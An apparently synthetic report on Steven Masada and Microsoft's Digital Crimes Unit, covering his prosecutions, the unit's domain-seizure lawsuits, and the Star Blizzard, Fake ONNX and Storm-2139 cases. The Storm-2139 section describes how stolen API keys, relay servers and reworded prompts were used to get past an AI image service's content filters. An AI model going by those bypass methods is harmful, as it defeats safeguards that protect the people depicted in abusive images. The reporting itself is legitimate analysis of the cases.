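# Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit: career and cases

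## From federal prosecutor to head of the Digital Crimes Unit

Steven Masada is a former US federal prosecutor who leads Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), a team that investigates criminal groups online and sues them to take away the websites and servers they depend on. Microsoft calls this "disruption", and the aim is to stop an operation whether or not the police arrest anyone.

Masada's name appears in discussions of AI misuse because he signs the Digital Crimes Unit's announcements. In January 2025, his *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* disclosed a lawsuit against people accused of building tools to bypass the safety controls on AI services. Microsoft now calls this network Storm-2139. In September 2026, he announced an action against EvilTokens, a phishing service that used AI to pick its targets. *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker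 service that used AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Microsoft seized 50 websites and UK police arrested two men. Most of Masada's career came before these cases, and the unit developed its legal method years before generative AI.

### The career in outline

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Steven Masada*, the fuller of two short biographies, he was first a law clerk to Judge Richard C. Tallman of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and then a commercial litigator at a private firm. He then spent more than twelve years in Seattle as an Assistant US Attorney, a federal prosecutor, and by the end he headed the office's cybercrime and intellectual property team. At Microsoft he started in the Law Enforcement and National Security team, where he advised on government surveillance and lawful access to data, before moving to the DCU.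 He also sits on the steering committee of the institute's Ransomware Task Force. The Council of Europe's *Steven Masada* gives the same order of jobs in less detail.

Neither biography includes dates. In *A Peek Inside Microsoft's Global Fight Against Cyber Threats* (2025), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Masada said he had spent about three years at Microsoft and about a dozen at the Justice Department. That would make him a prosecutor from around 2010 and a Microsoft employee from around 2022, which fits the court cases below.

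### The Capital One case

Masada's best documented prosecution is that of Paige Thompson, a former Amazon Web Services engineer, for what was then the second largest data breach in US history, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-AWS Worker Behind Massive Hack Resentenced to Time Served* (2025). In their first full account, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle Tech Worker Indicted on Federal Charges for Wire Fraud* (2019), prosecutors alleged that Thompson wrote software to find customers of a cloud company with misconfigured firewalls. They said she used the gaps to get into the servers of the bank Capital One and more than 30 other organisations, copied their data, and used some of their computing power to mine cryptocurrency for herself.

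Thompson shared information about the theft with another user of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that user warned Capital One on 17 July 2019. The bank confirmed the intrusion two days later and called the FBI. On 29 July agents searched Thompson's home and found a copy of the data on her devices, but no evidence that she had sold or shared it. On 28 August a grand jury indicted her on two counts, wire fraud and computer fraud and abuse. The Justice Department named Masada and Andrew Friedman as the prosecutors.

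The court repeatedly postponed the trial, from November 2019 to June 2022, and prosecutors added charges in the meantime. On 17 June 2022 the jury convicted Thompson on seven counts: one of wire fraud, five of accessing protected computers without permission, and one of damaging a protected computer. It acquitted her of access device fraud and aggravated identity theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* (2022) lists Masada last of four prosecutors. Friedman gave the closing argument, and the document does not describe Masada's role in the courtroom.

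In October 2022 Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced Thompson to time served and five years of probation, though prosecutors had asked for seven years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency* (2022) lists the other three prosecutors but not Masada. The government appealed, and in the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), two of the three judges threw out the sentence and sent the case back. In November 2025 Lasnik again imposed time served, with five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement. He also kept in place an order to repay $40.7 million, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* (2025). Masada can take some credit for the indictment and conviction, but as far as the record shows, he had no part in the long dispute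 over the sentence, which brought the government no further prison time.

### Other prosecutions

Masada also worked on the case against FIN7, a hacking group of more than 70 people that stole payment card numbers from restaurants, casinos and hotels. Its members emailed businesses files containing malicious software and often telephoned to make the emails more convincing. Once an employee opened the file, the hackers could access the card data. The U.S. Department of Justice named Masada as a prosecutor in the sentencings of three members. Fedir Hladyr, a manager, got ten years in April 2021 (U.S. Department of Justice's *High-level organizer of notorious hacking group FIN7 sentenced to ten years*). Andrii Kolpakov got seven years that June, and Denys Iarmak got five in April 2022.

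In 2021, the Seattle office estimated the damage at more than $3 billion, but a year later the U.S. Department of Justice's *Member of Hacking Group Sentenced* put it at more than $1 billion. The prosecution won a departmental award in May 2023. By then Masada was a "former" Assistant US Attorney, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Team from Western Washington honored for investigation and prosecution*.

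The department announced two other cases when they were still only accusations. In July 2020 it unsealed charges against Andrey Turchin, a citizen of Kazakhstan known as "fxmsp". He allegedly broke into hundreds of networks and sold access to other criminals for anywhere from a couple of thousand dollars to over a hundred thousand. Masada is the only prosecutor named in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Kazakhstan, known as “fxmsp,” charged with computer fraud*. In March 2021 he and Jehiel Baer brought an indictment against Till Kottmann, a Swiss hacker accused of copying source code and confidential files and publishing data from more than 100 organisations. The FBI seized a website Kottmann ran, but Kottmann remained in Lucerne, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swiss Hacker indicted for conspiracy, wire fraud, and aggravated identity theft*.

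These cases show how much a cybercrime prosecution depends on getting the suspect into custody. Police caught the three FIN7 men only because they had travelled to Germany, Spain and Thailand. Iarmak and other members of the group knew about the first arrests but kept attacking US businesses.

### How the Digital Crimes Unit works

Microsoft can sue people who infringe its rights, as anyone can, but only the state can arrest them, search their houses or bring criminal charges. A civil suit can begin against "John Doe" defendants, a placeholder name for people whose identities are unknown or not yet disclosed. The court's order can also apply to property instead of a person. The registry that runs .com is an American company, so a US judge can order it to hand over a web address even if the person using it lives in a country that will not extradite them.

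The unit dates from 2008. Richard Boscovich joined Microsoft that year after 17 years as a federal prosecutor in Florida, according to the RSA Conference's *Richard Boscovich*. In an interview published by Microsoft, he described the founding idea. Criminals at the time ran their malicious software through web domains. Boscovich reasoned that registering a domain is much like leasing property, and the law already let courts take away property used for wrongdoing. Early targets included Rustock, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent billions of spam emails a day. By mid-2025, by Masada's count, the DCU had about 30 staff and had filed 31 legal actions since 2010.

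A case starts with analysts tracing the domains and servers behind an operation, and investigators sometimes sit unannounced in the chat channels where criminals advertise. To sue, the lawyers also need to show that the operation wronged Microsoft itself. Masada told the podcast that the primary basis is always intellectual property. One argument is that malicious software often copies Microsoft's application programming interfaces (APIs), the code through which one program calls on another, and so infringes copyright. Boscovich credits *Google v. Oracle* in 2021 with establishing that APIs are copyrightable, but the Supreme Court only assumed this for the sake of argument and decided for Google on other grounds. A lower appeals court had earlier ruled that such code could be copyrighted.

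Microsoft then files a civil complaint under seal, which temporarily keeps it off the public record, and asks for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant this order *ex parte*, without warning or hearing the other side, if the evidence shows immediate and irreparable harm. Secrecy matters because defendants would move to another domain if they had any warning. Under the federal rules, the order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it, so Microsoft must then request a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends.

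Once Microsoft has the order, the registry seizes the domains by disabling them or transferring them to Microsoft's control. The DCU often points them to a "sinkhole", a server of its own. Infected computers then connect to Microsoft instead of their old controller, which shows where the victims are. Microsoft shares this data with subscribers for free.

After the seizure, the court unseals the case, Microsoft publishes its announcement, and the defendants get formal notice. The lawsuit also allows civil discovery, court-backed demands for records that can identify John Doe defendants. The DCU may then amend its complaint to name them. It can also make a criminal referral by giving its evidence to a body such as the FBI or Europol. The authorities decide whether to bring charges.

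Few defendants of this kind come to court. If they don't, Microsoft can ask for a default judgment, which is a ruling in its favour because nobody answered, and a permanent injunction over the domains. The judge then generally treats the facts in the complaint as admitted. A default judgment is a legal win, but because no one has argued the other side, it is much weaker evidence of what the defendants did than a jury verdict like the one against Thompson.

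Criminals usually rebuild after a disruption, and Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes tracking how they do so as part of the work. To respond faster, the DCU has asked judges to appoint a court monitor since its first action against a state-backed group in 2016. The monitor can approve further seizures after a phone hearing within a day or two. The 2016 action targeted a Russian group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, which had hacked Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Masada said that when the group attacked Ukrainian systems in 2022, the DCU went back to the monitor and seized the new domains.

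The unit can also act without going to a judge. Its software searches for servers running malicious code that infringes copyright and sends their hosting companies removal notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that film studios use against pirated copies. Hosting companies outside the US have no duty to comply with these notices.

Masada's favourite example of this approach working is Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam accused of creating and selling some 750 million fake Microsoft accounts. After two rounds of seizures, he said, new accounts fell from about 30 million a month to almost none, and the group and one of its main competitors announced that they would stop selling Microsoft accounts. These figures are Microsoft's own, and they don't show how much of the crime moved elsewhere. It may have moved because, by Masada's account, the group had also been selling fake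 Google and Yahoo accounts, and its promise covered only Microsoft's.

### Job titles and missing dates

Masada's title has changed, but Microsoft's website is a poor guide to when, because the titles on his old posts have changed too. His January 2025 post first appeared under "Assistant General Counsel", a rank Boscovich also held, so the title alone did not identify the head of the unit. The Council of Europe adds "Director" to it. In December 2025, Microsoft still listed him as "Assistant General Counsel" on all his posts. By late October 2026, Microsoft's index page *The Digital Crimes Unit* listed those same posts under "Associate General Counsel and General Manager". A month later, another page of the index showed that title on a post from October 2024.

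That is not evidence of a promotion in 2024, because Microsoft evidently puts people's current titles on their old posts. Amy Hogan-Burney, who ran the DCU before Masada, is listed as a general manager on her 2022 and 2023 posts in an older copy of the site kept by Microsoft, and as a corporate vice president on later copies of the same posts. The best dated evidence is the EvilTokens post of 22 September 2026, which has Masada's new title in a byline formatted differently from the rest, as if someone had typed it in for that post alone. His title probably changed between December 2025 and that date.

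It is harder to establish when Masada took over the unit. Hogan-Burney signed its announcements in April, October and December 2023, but that does not prove she was still running it from day to day. By then she was head of Cybersecurity Policy and Protection. According to the Warsaw Security Forum's *Amy Hogan-Burney*, this larger group includes the DCU, and she led it after leading the unit itself. Masada could have taken charge at any point between joining Microsoft and June 2025, when the podcast came out and he introduced himself as the person who runs the unit. His biographies don't give the date, his law school or the name of the private firm. The earliest Microsoft announcement under his name, on the Russian hacking group Star Blizzard, is dated 3 October 2024.

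## Star Blizzard and Fake ONNX: the cases of late 2024

The first two cases Masada announced used the same legal method against very different opponents. Star Blizzard is a hacking group that breaks into email accounts to gather intelligence, and the US and British governments attribute it to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Fake ONNX was a business in Egypt that sold phishing kits, ready-made fake emails and sign-in pages, to anyone who would pay. The courts unsealed Microsoft's seizure orders seven weeks apart. Star Blizzard was running a new campaign about six weeks after the order against it. An Egyptian court eventually convicted the man behind the Fake ONNX kits.

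### Star Blizzard

The group is also known as COLDRIVER and Callisto. US prosecutors had already brought criminal charges before Microsoft sued. In December 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Two Russian Nationals Working with Russia’s Federal Security Service Charged*, a grand jury indicted Ruslan Peretyatko, an officer in the FSB's Center 18, and another Russian, Andrey Korinets. They had allegedly targeted the accounts of current and former staff of US intelligence agencies and the Defense and State Departments, as well as officials, researchers and journalists in Britain. Prosecutors also alleged that material from some of these accounts reached the British and Russian press before the UK's 2019 elections. The US and Britain sanctioned both men. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information that would help find them or their accomplices, but a serving Russian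 intelligence officer is unlikely to be arrested while he stays in Russia.

The group usually relies on spear-phishing, sending emails written for one particular person. The hackers study the target, pose as someone the target trusts, and send a link to a fake sign-in page. Microsoft found that they ran these pages with Evilginx, a tool that copies the victim's login while passing it on to the real website. They could then read the victim's email. In Microsoft's *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats*, published on 3 October 2024, Masada wrote that the company had identified 82 targeted customers since January 2023, or about one attack a week. Over much the same period, the group targeted more than 30 news, research and campaigning organisations. It was particularly aggressive towards former intelligence officials, experts on Russia, and Russians living in the US.

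On the day of Masada's post, the federal court in Washington, D.C. unsealed the lawsuit and an order that let Microsoft seize 66 domains. Microsoft's co-plaintiff was the NGO-ISAC, through which nonprofits share information about cyberattacks. One of its members, the digital rights group Access Now, filed a supporting declaration that included statements from Russian victims, according to The Citizen Lab's *Disrupting COLDRIVER* (2024). The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had exposed one of Star Blizzard's campaigns with Access Now that August.

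The Justice Department seized another 41 domains at the same time, under a criminal warrant from a federal court in California, bringing the total to 107. Some of the 41 were named like online pharmacies and others like login pages. By early December, Microsoft and the NGO-ISAC had taken 75 more through a supplemental filing, according to Microsoft's law firm, Crowell & Moring (2024). Masada had said that one reason for suing was that an open case would let the unit act quickly against any new domains it found.

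Masada expected Star Blizzard to keep building new infrastructure after the action, but argued that rebuilding would take time and money just before the US presidential election. He also hoped to learn more about the group through the lawsuit. He conceded that publicity had not deterred it, since Access Now and the Citizen Lab had found what they believed was at least one more Star Blizzard case after their August report. The Citizen Lab researchers also hoped to make the hackers stop and rebuild, and expected the hacking to resume.

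### What the group did after the seizures

In mid-November 2024, Star Blizzard tried a new tactic, in which it posed as a US government official and emailed its usual kinds of target an invitation to a WhatsApp group about helping Ukrainian nonprofits. The email contained a QR code that the hackers had deliberately broken so that the target would write back. Anyone who did got a link to a page with a second code. Scanning that code connected the victim's WhatsApp account to the hackers' device, which let them read and copy the messages.

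This campaign seems to have ended by the end of the month. When Microsoft described it in January 2025, its analysts wrote that the seizures, by then more than 180 websites, had only "a short-term impact" on the group's phishing, and that the group had quickly moved to new domains. They thought the group had probably switched to WhatsApp in response to published reports about its methods, and did not list the loss of the domains as a cause. The group had also changed its methods before the lawsuit. In December 2023 Microsoft described how the group used email marketing platforms to hide its domains, and by early 2024 the group had stopped doing so.

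Star Blizzard also began to use malware more. SecurityWeek's *Russia-Linked APT Star Blizzard Uses ClickFix to Deploy New LostKeys Malware* covers Google's warning about LostKeys, a new program that steals information. The group spread it with ClickFix, a trick that gets victims to run a harmful command themselves. The group also kept stealing passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *French NGO Reporters Without Borders Targeted by Star Blizzard* describes a fake sign-in page for the email service ProtonMail that kept the victim's cursor locked in the password field.

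The evidence hardest to reconcile with Masada's case came nearly two years after the seizures, in Microsoft's *Star Blizzard refines phishing and malware delivery with the RedFlick technique* (2026). Microsoft had counted at least 13 large phishing campaigns by Star Blizzard since January 2026, each with tens to hundreds of emails. The group had previously written to people one at a time. According to *Russian hackers Star Blizzard expand targeting, change up tactics to reach Ukraine* (Starks, 2026), Microsoft believed the group had probably adopted a mass-mailing platform. The activity had affected more than 100 organisations, mainly in the US and Britain.

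Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian FSB-linked hackers scale up phishing attacks against Ukraine supporters* that in January and February the hackers emailed users of a Ukrainian email provider about invented tax audits and unpaid fines. In March they moved on to other countries, often with invitations to fake conferences. They also began sending messages from accounts on websites they had broken into, after mostly using free email services before. A target who replied usually got a password-protected archive. Opening a file inside it set off RedFlick, which needed only that one step from the victim, while ClickFix had needed several. RedFlick then used the computer's own task scheduler to install a backdoor, a program that gives the hackers continuing access.

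Microsoft has not published enough evidence to show whether the seizures worked. The first new campaign it described began after the election, which fits Masada's claim that the seizures would hurt the group at a sensitive time. But Microsoft published no count of attacks in the weeks before the vote, so the timing may be a coincidence. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of the unit's cases, has since credited the action with having "shielded thousands of targets" and raised the group's costs. It gives no figures for either claim, and Masada had counted only 82 targeted customers in about 20 months. That count and the 100 organisations of 2026 measure different things, so they cannot show how much the hacking grew, but they give no sign that it shrank.

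### Fake ONNX

Masada announced the second case on 21 November 2024, in Microsoft's *Targeting the cybercrime supply chain*. The main defendant was Abanoub Nady, an Egyptian who called himself "MRxC0DER" online. He sold phishing kits under several brands, including Caffeine and ONNX, and Microsoft had traced his activity back to 2017. By Microsoft's count, his operation was among the five largest kit providers by email volume in the first half of 2024. Banks and brokers were frequent targets, and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, had warned its members about the kits.

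Nady ran the business much like a software company. Customers subscribed through the messaging app Telegram at a Basic, Professional or Enterprise level, for [$150 to $550 a month]. Enterprise customers could pay extra for "Unlimited VIP Support", which included step-by-step help in using the kits. Instructional videos were also available on social media.

 These prices come from ITPro's *‘Adversary in the middle attacks’ are becoming hackers’ go-to method*.

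The kits' selling point was that they defeated two-step login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password. They did this with the same kind of relay that Star Blizzard used. An attack might start with an email containing a QR code, which security filters process only as an image. The code leads to a fake sign-in page, and the kit passes whatever the victim types there to the real site. When the real site requires the second proof, the victim supplies that too. The site then issues a session cookie, a small piece of data that marks the user as logged in. The kit copies the cookie, and the attacker can use it to open the account without the password or the second proof.

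The real ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, is an open format for moving machine-learning models between software tools. LF Projects, part of the Linux Foundation, owns the trademark, so it joined Microsoft as co-plaintiff in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. They accused Nady and several John Doe defendants of misusing the name. The court granted a temporary restraining order, and Microsoft took control of 240 domains. LF AI & Data, another Linux Foundation body, put the number at 256, and neither side has explained the difference. Masada wrote that the action would permanently stop the use of these domains, but a temporary order cannot do that by itself.

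He also explained that Microsoft had named Nady to deter others, as the unit does when it has identified someone independently. The security company DarkAtlas had already published the name that year.

### The supply-chain argument

Masada's reason for going after Nady, and not the people who used his kits, is that many of those who send phishing emails rent their tools. They may go on to commit fraud, steal data or install ransomware, and there are too many of them to sue one by one. But if they all depend on one supplier, removing that supplier interrupts them all at once. It should also make the business look riskier and more expensive to anyone thinking of entering it.

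The design of Fake ONNX suited this argument. Customers could buy their own domains elsewhere and connect them to Nady's servers, so cutting off the servers could disable phishing sites that Microsoft had never found. Star Blizzard has no such customers, so seizing its domains could slow only Star Blizzard.

The seizure's weakness is that customers can switch to another kit. Masada acknowledged that "other providers will fill the void". Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) says a rival kit probably became popular because of disruptions to services like Caffeine, one of Nady's brands. Switching still takes criminals time and money, since they have to find, buy and learn to use a new kit. How much the seizure helped depends on how long that took and whether the total amount of phishing fell in the meantime. Neither Masada's post nor Microsoft's later summary of the case gives these figures.

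By June 2026 Microsoft was presenting action against the supply chain as a new approach, in contrast to action against "individual services". It had just moved against two malware tools at once because they shared infrastructure. By that standard, the Fake ONNX case followed the old approach.

### The convictions in Egypt

Fake ONNX stands out because the people behind it went on trial in their home country, Egypt. The fullest accounts come from the Saudi newspaper Okaz, but they are not entirely reliable, and one wrongly describes Microsoft as run from Virginia. According to Okaz, the case began when US prosecutors in Virginia sent a memorandum to their Egyptian counterparts. The Egyptian file has a 2024 number, so it was probably open within weeks of Masada's announcement, or even before it.

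Prosecutors charged five men aged 24 to 26 from Sharqia, a province in the Nile Delta. They arrested four, and the fifth was abroad, possibly in eastern Europe. The defence called the platform an immature technical experiment and said the men had been developing tools to test security, not to make money from crime.

The Economic Court in Mansoura did not accept this. In February 2026, according to Microsoft, it sentenced Nady and other members of the group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000, which is what one customer on the most expensive subscription would have paid in four and a half years. Okaz reported that the court also confiscated their equipment and cryptocurrency and sent them for trial on money-laundering charges. Okaz did not say which of the five had been abroad or whether he had since been caught, so he may not be in prison.

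Microsoft's lawsuit seems to have helped Egyptian prosecutors, who used the US court records to connect the name MRxC0DER to a real person, according to Okaz. The Digital Crimes Unit also worked with Egypt's telecoms regulator on technical reports for the case. This is a better argument for naming Nady than the deterrence Masada had hoped for, which is hard to measure. The lawsuit may not have been essential, though, because DarkAtlas had already named Nady and US prosecutors had sent their own memorandum.

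No one had to extradite Nady or wait for him to travel, as US prosecutors had to with the FIN7 hackers, because Egypt was willing to try its own citizens for attacks on an American company. Peretyatko's name has been public since December 2023, but he allegedly hacked for the state that would have to arrest him.

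## Storm-2139: the lawsuit over stolen access to AI services

Four weeks after Masada announced the Fake ONNX seizure, Microsoft sued members of Storm-2139 in its first case against people accused of making harmful content with AI. The defendants had allegedly used stolen access to Microsoft's systems to generate thousands of images, many of them nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft used the lawsuit to seize a website and identify four of the alleged members. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a judgment or criminal charges.

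### The stolen keys

Companies can run OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers. Anyone who has the key can use the service at the customer's expense. Security researchers call it LLMjacking when someone uses stolen customer credentials to access AI models or resell that access. LLM stands for "large language model", but the people in this case allegedly wanted the image generator.

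The case began on a Friday in July 2024, according to a feature Microsoft published in May 2025. Phillip Misner, who heads the company's AI Incident Detection and Response team, learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team revoked the key, but more stolen keys appeared on an anonymous message board known for hateful material. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the fullest account of the allegations, dates the fraud from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024. The affected customers included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

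Masada wrote that the network had collected the keys from public websites. Programmers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, and thieves run software to search for these keys. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, he blamed customers' "bad hygiene". In its complaint, however, Microsoft said it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys, and that it had evidence that at least one defendant had been active on a website where people trade data from breaches. Microsoft also acknowledged that keys were the default way to log in to most Azure services, although it advised customers to use another method for live products.

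### Creators, providers and users

Masada described the network's structure in his second Microsoft post on the case, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. "Creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and "users" made the images.

Users needed no key of their own and little technical skill. They typed a description of an image into a simple program, which sent it to a relay server. The relay attached a stolen key and passed the request to Microsoft, where it looked like a request from a paying customer. The image came back through the relay.

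Microsoft's filters, which check both the request and the result, still applied to people using a stolen key. Users reworded rejected requests until some got through, and told each other what had worked. Masada said on the podcast that the tools also picked out accounts with weaker filters, or with filters that could be turned down. Microsoft lets some approved business customers turn down their filters. The company says it has since blocked the methods these users found.

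The three categories overlap. Microsoft's diagram puts "Fiz" among the providers, but the complaint links him to the source code of the image program, and Masada called all four named defendants "primary developers". Microsoft's count of users also varies. In the complaint, Microsoft lists seven and concedes that three of them do not seem to have made anything that broke its rules. In its May feature, it counted ten and alleged that all of them had made prohibited images.

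### From ten John Does to four names

Microsoft sued ten John Doe defendants in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024 (case 1:24-cv-02323). The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft seized a website where, according to Masada, members shared images and talked to one another. When the court unsealed the case on 10 January 2025, Masada wrote that the seizure would help the unit find out who was behind the network, how it made money and what other infrastructure it used.

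On 27 February Microsoft filed the amended complaint, and Masada published his second post. They named four people:

- Arian Yadegarnia, or "Fiz", apparently in Iran, who allegedly controlled the image program's code and the web page that distributed it
- Alan Krysiak, or "Drago", apparently in the United Kingdom, who allegedly had stolen credentials and a version of the relay for Microsoft's service and several others
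- Phát Phùng Tấn, or "Asakuri", apparently in Vietnam, who faces much the same allegations as Krysiak
- Ricky Yuen, or "cg-dot", apparently in Hong Kong, who allegedly had a version of the relay for Google's cloud, with what looked like stolen Google keys

These remain allegations, and outsiders can't check the identifications. To show how members had discussed Fiz's real name, Masada's post reproduced anonymous messages and a LinkedIn profile with no followers, which are thin evidence for naming someone. Microsoft says it also relied on its investigation and civil discovery, but it has not published the findings from either.

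Microsoft had identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The person in Illinois was one of the original John Does. Microsoft had at first believed the three alleged providers in its lawsuit all lived abroad, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*. Microsoft dropped its claims against the person in Illinois "without prejudice", which leaves it free to sue again. The complaint refers only to "potential entanglements" between civil and criminal proceedings. One likely problem is that a defendant in a civil suit can demand the other side's evidence, and prosecutors may not want a suspect to see it yet.

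Masada later told the podcast that the unit had identified about a dozen main actors and named the four developers it considered "most prolific and culpable". That can't fully explain whom the unit chose to name, because Microsoft also linked the person in Illinois to the relay software, and three of the named defendants allegedly had versions of it.

### What Microsoft is suing over

Microsoft makes seven claims concerning its computers, software, trademark and customers, and none for the harm done to the people in the images.

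The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, covers the break-in. It lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and Microsoft says its investigation alone cost far more. The company also sues under Virginia law for trespass to chattels, an old remedy for interfering with someone's belongings, in this case Microsoft's computers. It adds a Virginia claim for tortious interference with its contracts, because the defendants allegedly used up the amount of use that customers had paid for.

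Microsoft brings two claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It treats its key system as the lock and the Azure software behind it as the work. It accuses some defendants of breaking the lock and some of supplying tools to do so. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 violations under each claim. At that minimum, each claim could be worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

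Microsoft does not accuse Yuen of entering its systems, and its only copyright claim against him is the one about supplying tools. That claim looks weak because Microsoft has to show that his tools were primarily for getting past its own technical protections, yet it describes his version of the relay as designed for Google's cloud.

The trademark claim, under the Lanham Act, depends on Content Credentials, data that Microsoft attaches to images made with its AI. The data records where an image came from and includes the company's trademark. It helped investigators trace many of the images, but Microsoft argues that it could also lead people to think the company had approved them. However, Microsoft attached the data itself, and the defendants' system could allegedly remove it.

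The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) lets Microsoft treat the providers and the users who made harmful images as one criminal enterprise. To win, it must prove a pattern of crimes, in this case wire fraud and the misuse of stolen access credentials. If it succeeds, it can recover three times its losses, plus legal fees.

Microsoft also has to explain why a court in Virginia can judge people in Iran or Vietnam. It argues that the defendants chose web addresses ending in .org and .net, and that the companies running both registries are in Reston, Virginia. The defendants' relay also saved the images to an Amazon computer in the state. If these links are not enough, Microsoft relies on a federal rule that lets the court consider a foreign defendant's dealings with the whole country, including the use of American cloud companies. The argument about web addresses would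 cover almost anyone with a .org or .net site, so the saved images are a more convincing link. Even if the court accepts these arguments, Microsoft will struggle to collect damages from someone in Iran.

### Did the lawsuit deter anyone?

Masada wrote that the reaction after the court unsealed the case showed how such lawsuits can have "a powerful deterrent impact" on a network's members. Members of Storm-2139 speculated about who the John Does were, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One email, sent the day after the unsealing, advised the lawyers to look for "drago". Another, which CyberScoop quotes, described a separate group selling Azure access and added, "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything." People on the network's channels published the lawyers' names and personal information, and in some cases photographs.

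The reaction shows that the lawsuit alarmed people, but Masada gives no evidence that any of them stopped. Someone who fears exposure may quit or just hide better, and publishing a lawyer's photograph looks more like retaliation than backing down. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* treats the exposure of the lawyers as a drawback of the action, while Masada counted it as a sign of impact.

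Better evidence would be a fall in the use of stolen keys, or members leaving the business. Microsoft has published evidence of neither for Storm-2139. On the podcast, Masada's example of disruption leading to deterrence was Storm-1152, the Vietnamese sellers of fake accounts, for whom he had figures.

Microsoft's own complaint makes Masada's claim of a powerful deterrent harder to accept. On the day he made it, the company told the court that the defendants were "a continuing threat" and would probably resume if they got more keys. Microsoft had a reason to stress the danger, because it wanted an injunction. It also said that the defendants would have kept using the stolen credentials after September 2024, three months before it sued, if it had not replaced them.

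The lawsuit was more clearly useful for gathering evidence. Maurice Mason, a principal investigator in the Digital Crimes Unit, said that as the pressure grew, members "started giving up information on each other". According to Microsoft, the anonymous tips helped investigators name defendants. But the tips need careful handling, since people trying to shift blame have a motive to lie. Masada said on the podcast that the members were "all financially motivated", which contradicts the tip that the original defendants sold nothing. The complaint does not settle this, because it alleges that five people "and/or" some of them sold access.

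Three days after the unsealing, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (2025), "Not sure this will matter in the end, but it's a positive move." He gave no reasons for his doubt. One of his readers called the case "performance art" because Microsoft was suing people it couldn't name. The February complaint partly addressed the reader's objection but didn't resolve Schneier's doubt.

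Criminals kept stealing access to AI systems. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, described attackers harvesting credentials from AI systems left exposed online. Nothing connects those attackers to Storm-2139. The lawsuit may have deterred some criminals, but the continued attacks mean that any wider deterrent effect was limited.

### Masada's part and his position on AI misuse

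Masada signed both posts and later discussed the case as head of the unit, but Misner described the detection, Mason the investigation, and Richard Boscovich the legal work. Lawyers from the firm Orrick filed the complaint, which lists Boscovich as counsel but doesn't include Masada's name. Masada said that "we" had used discretion in choosing whom to name, so he may have made or approved that decision, but the public documents don't show who did.

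In his two posts, he argued for responding to AI misuse with technical safeguards, lawsuits and new criminal law. In January he wrote that Microsoft builds protections into the model, the platform and the applications, and would strengthen them with what it learned from the investigation. He does not expect these protections to stop everyone. On the podcast he called it "a little bit of cat and mouse", and said his team's job was to hold to account those who got through.

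He also wants laws that give the authorities better tools against people who use AI to harm others. He says little about what the new offences should be and refers readers to a 42-page Microsoft report for details. The lawsuit helps explain why he wants new laws, since Microsoft can sue over its software and its trademark but can't sue on behalf of the women in the images or send anyone to prison. Masada doesn't discuss in either post whether Microsoft should stop making API keys the default.

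### No reported judgment or charges

Law360's tracking page for the lawsuit, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), lists Michael Nachmanoff as the judge and shows no judgment. The defendants in the title now start with Doe 4, which fits the amended complaint and suggests that the court accepted it.

Microsoft says in its list of the unit's cases that the action "severed the group's revenue streams", but gives no amount. As of July 2026, the list's entry on Storm-2139 mentioned no judgment, arrest or conviction. Microsoft would probably have included a similar result here, since the list reports the Egyptian sentences in the Fake ONNX case.

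In February 2025 Microsoft was still preparing criminal referrals. By the time Masada recorded the podcast at the RSAC security conference that year, the unit had sent what he called "extensive" referrals to the FBI, Europol and others. No charges have become public since. Prosecutors may have filed some under seal, may still be investigating, or may have decided not to act.

The civil case could still end in a default judgment. In 2015, the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, considered Microsoft's request for one in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8*, a 2014 lawsuit, after the defendants filed no opposition. A default judgment against Storm-2139 could give Microsoft a permanent injunction, but it would not show that the company had identified the four people correctly.

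## Cases since Storm-2139: malware, phishing kits and rented computers

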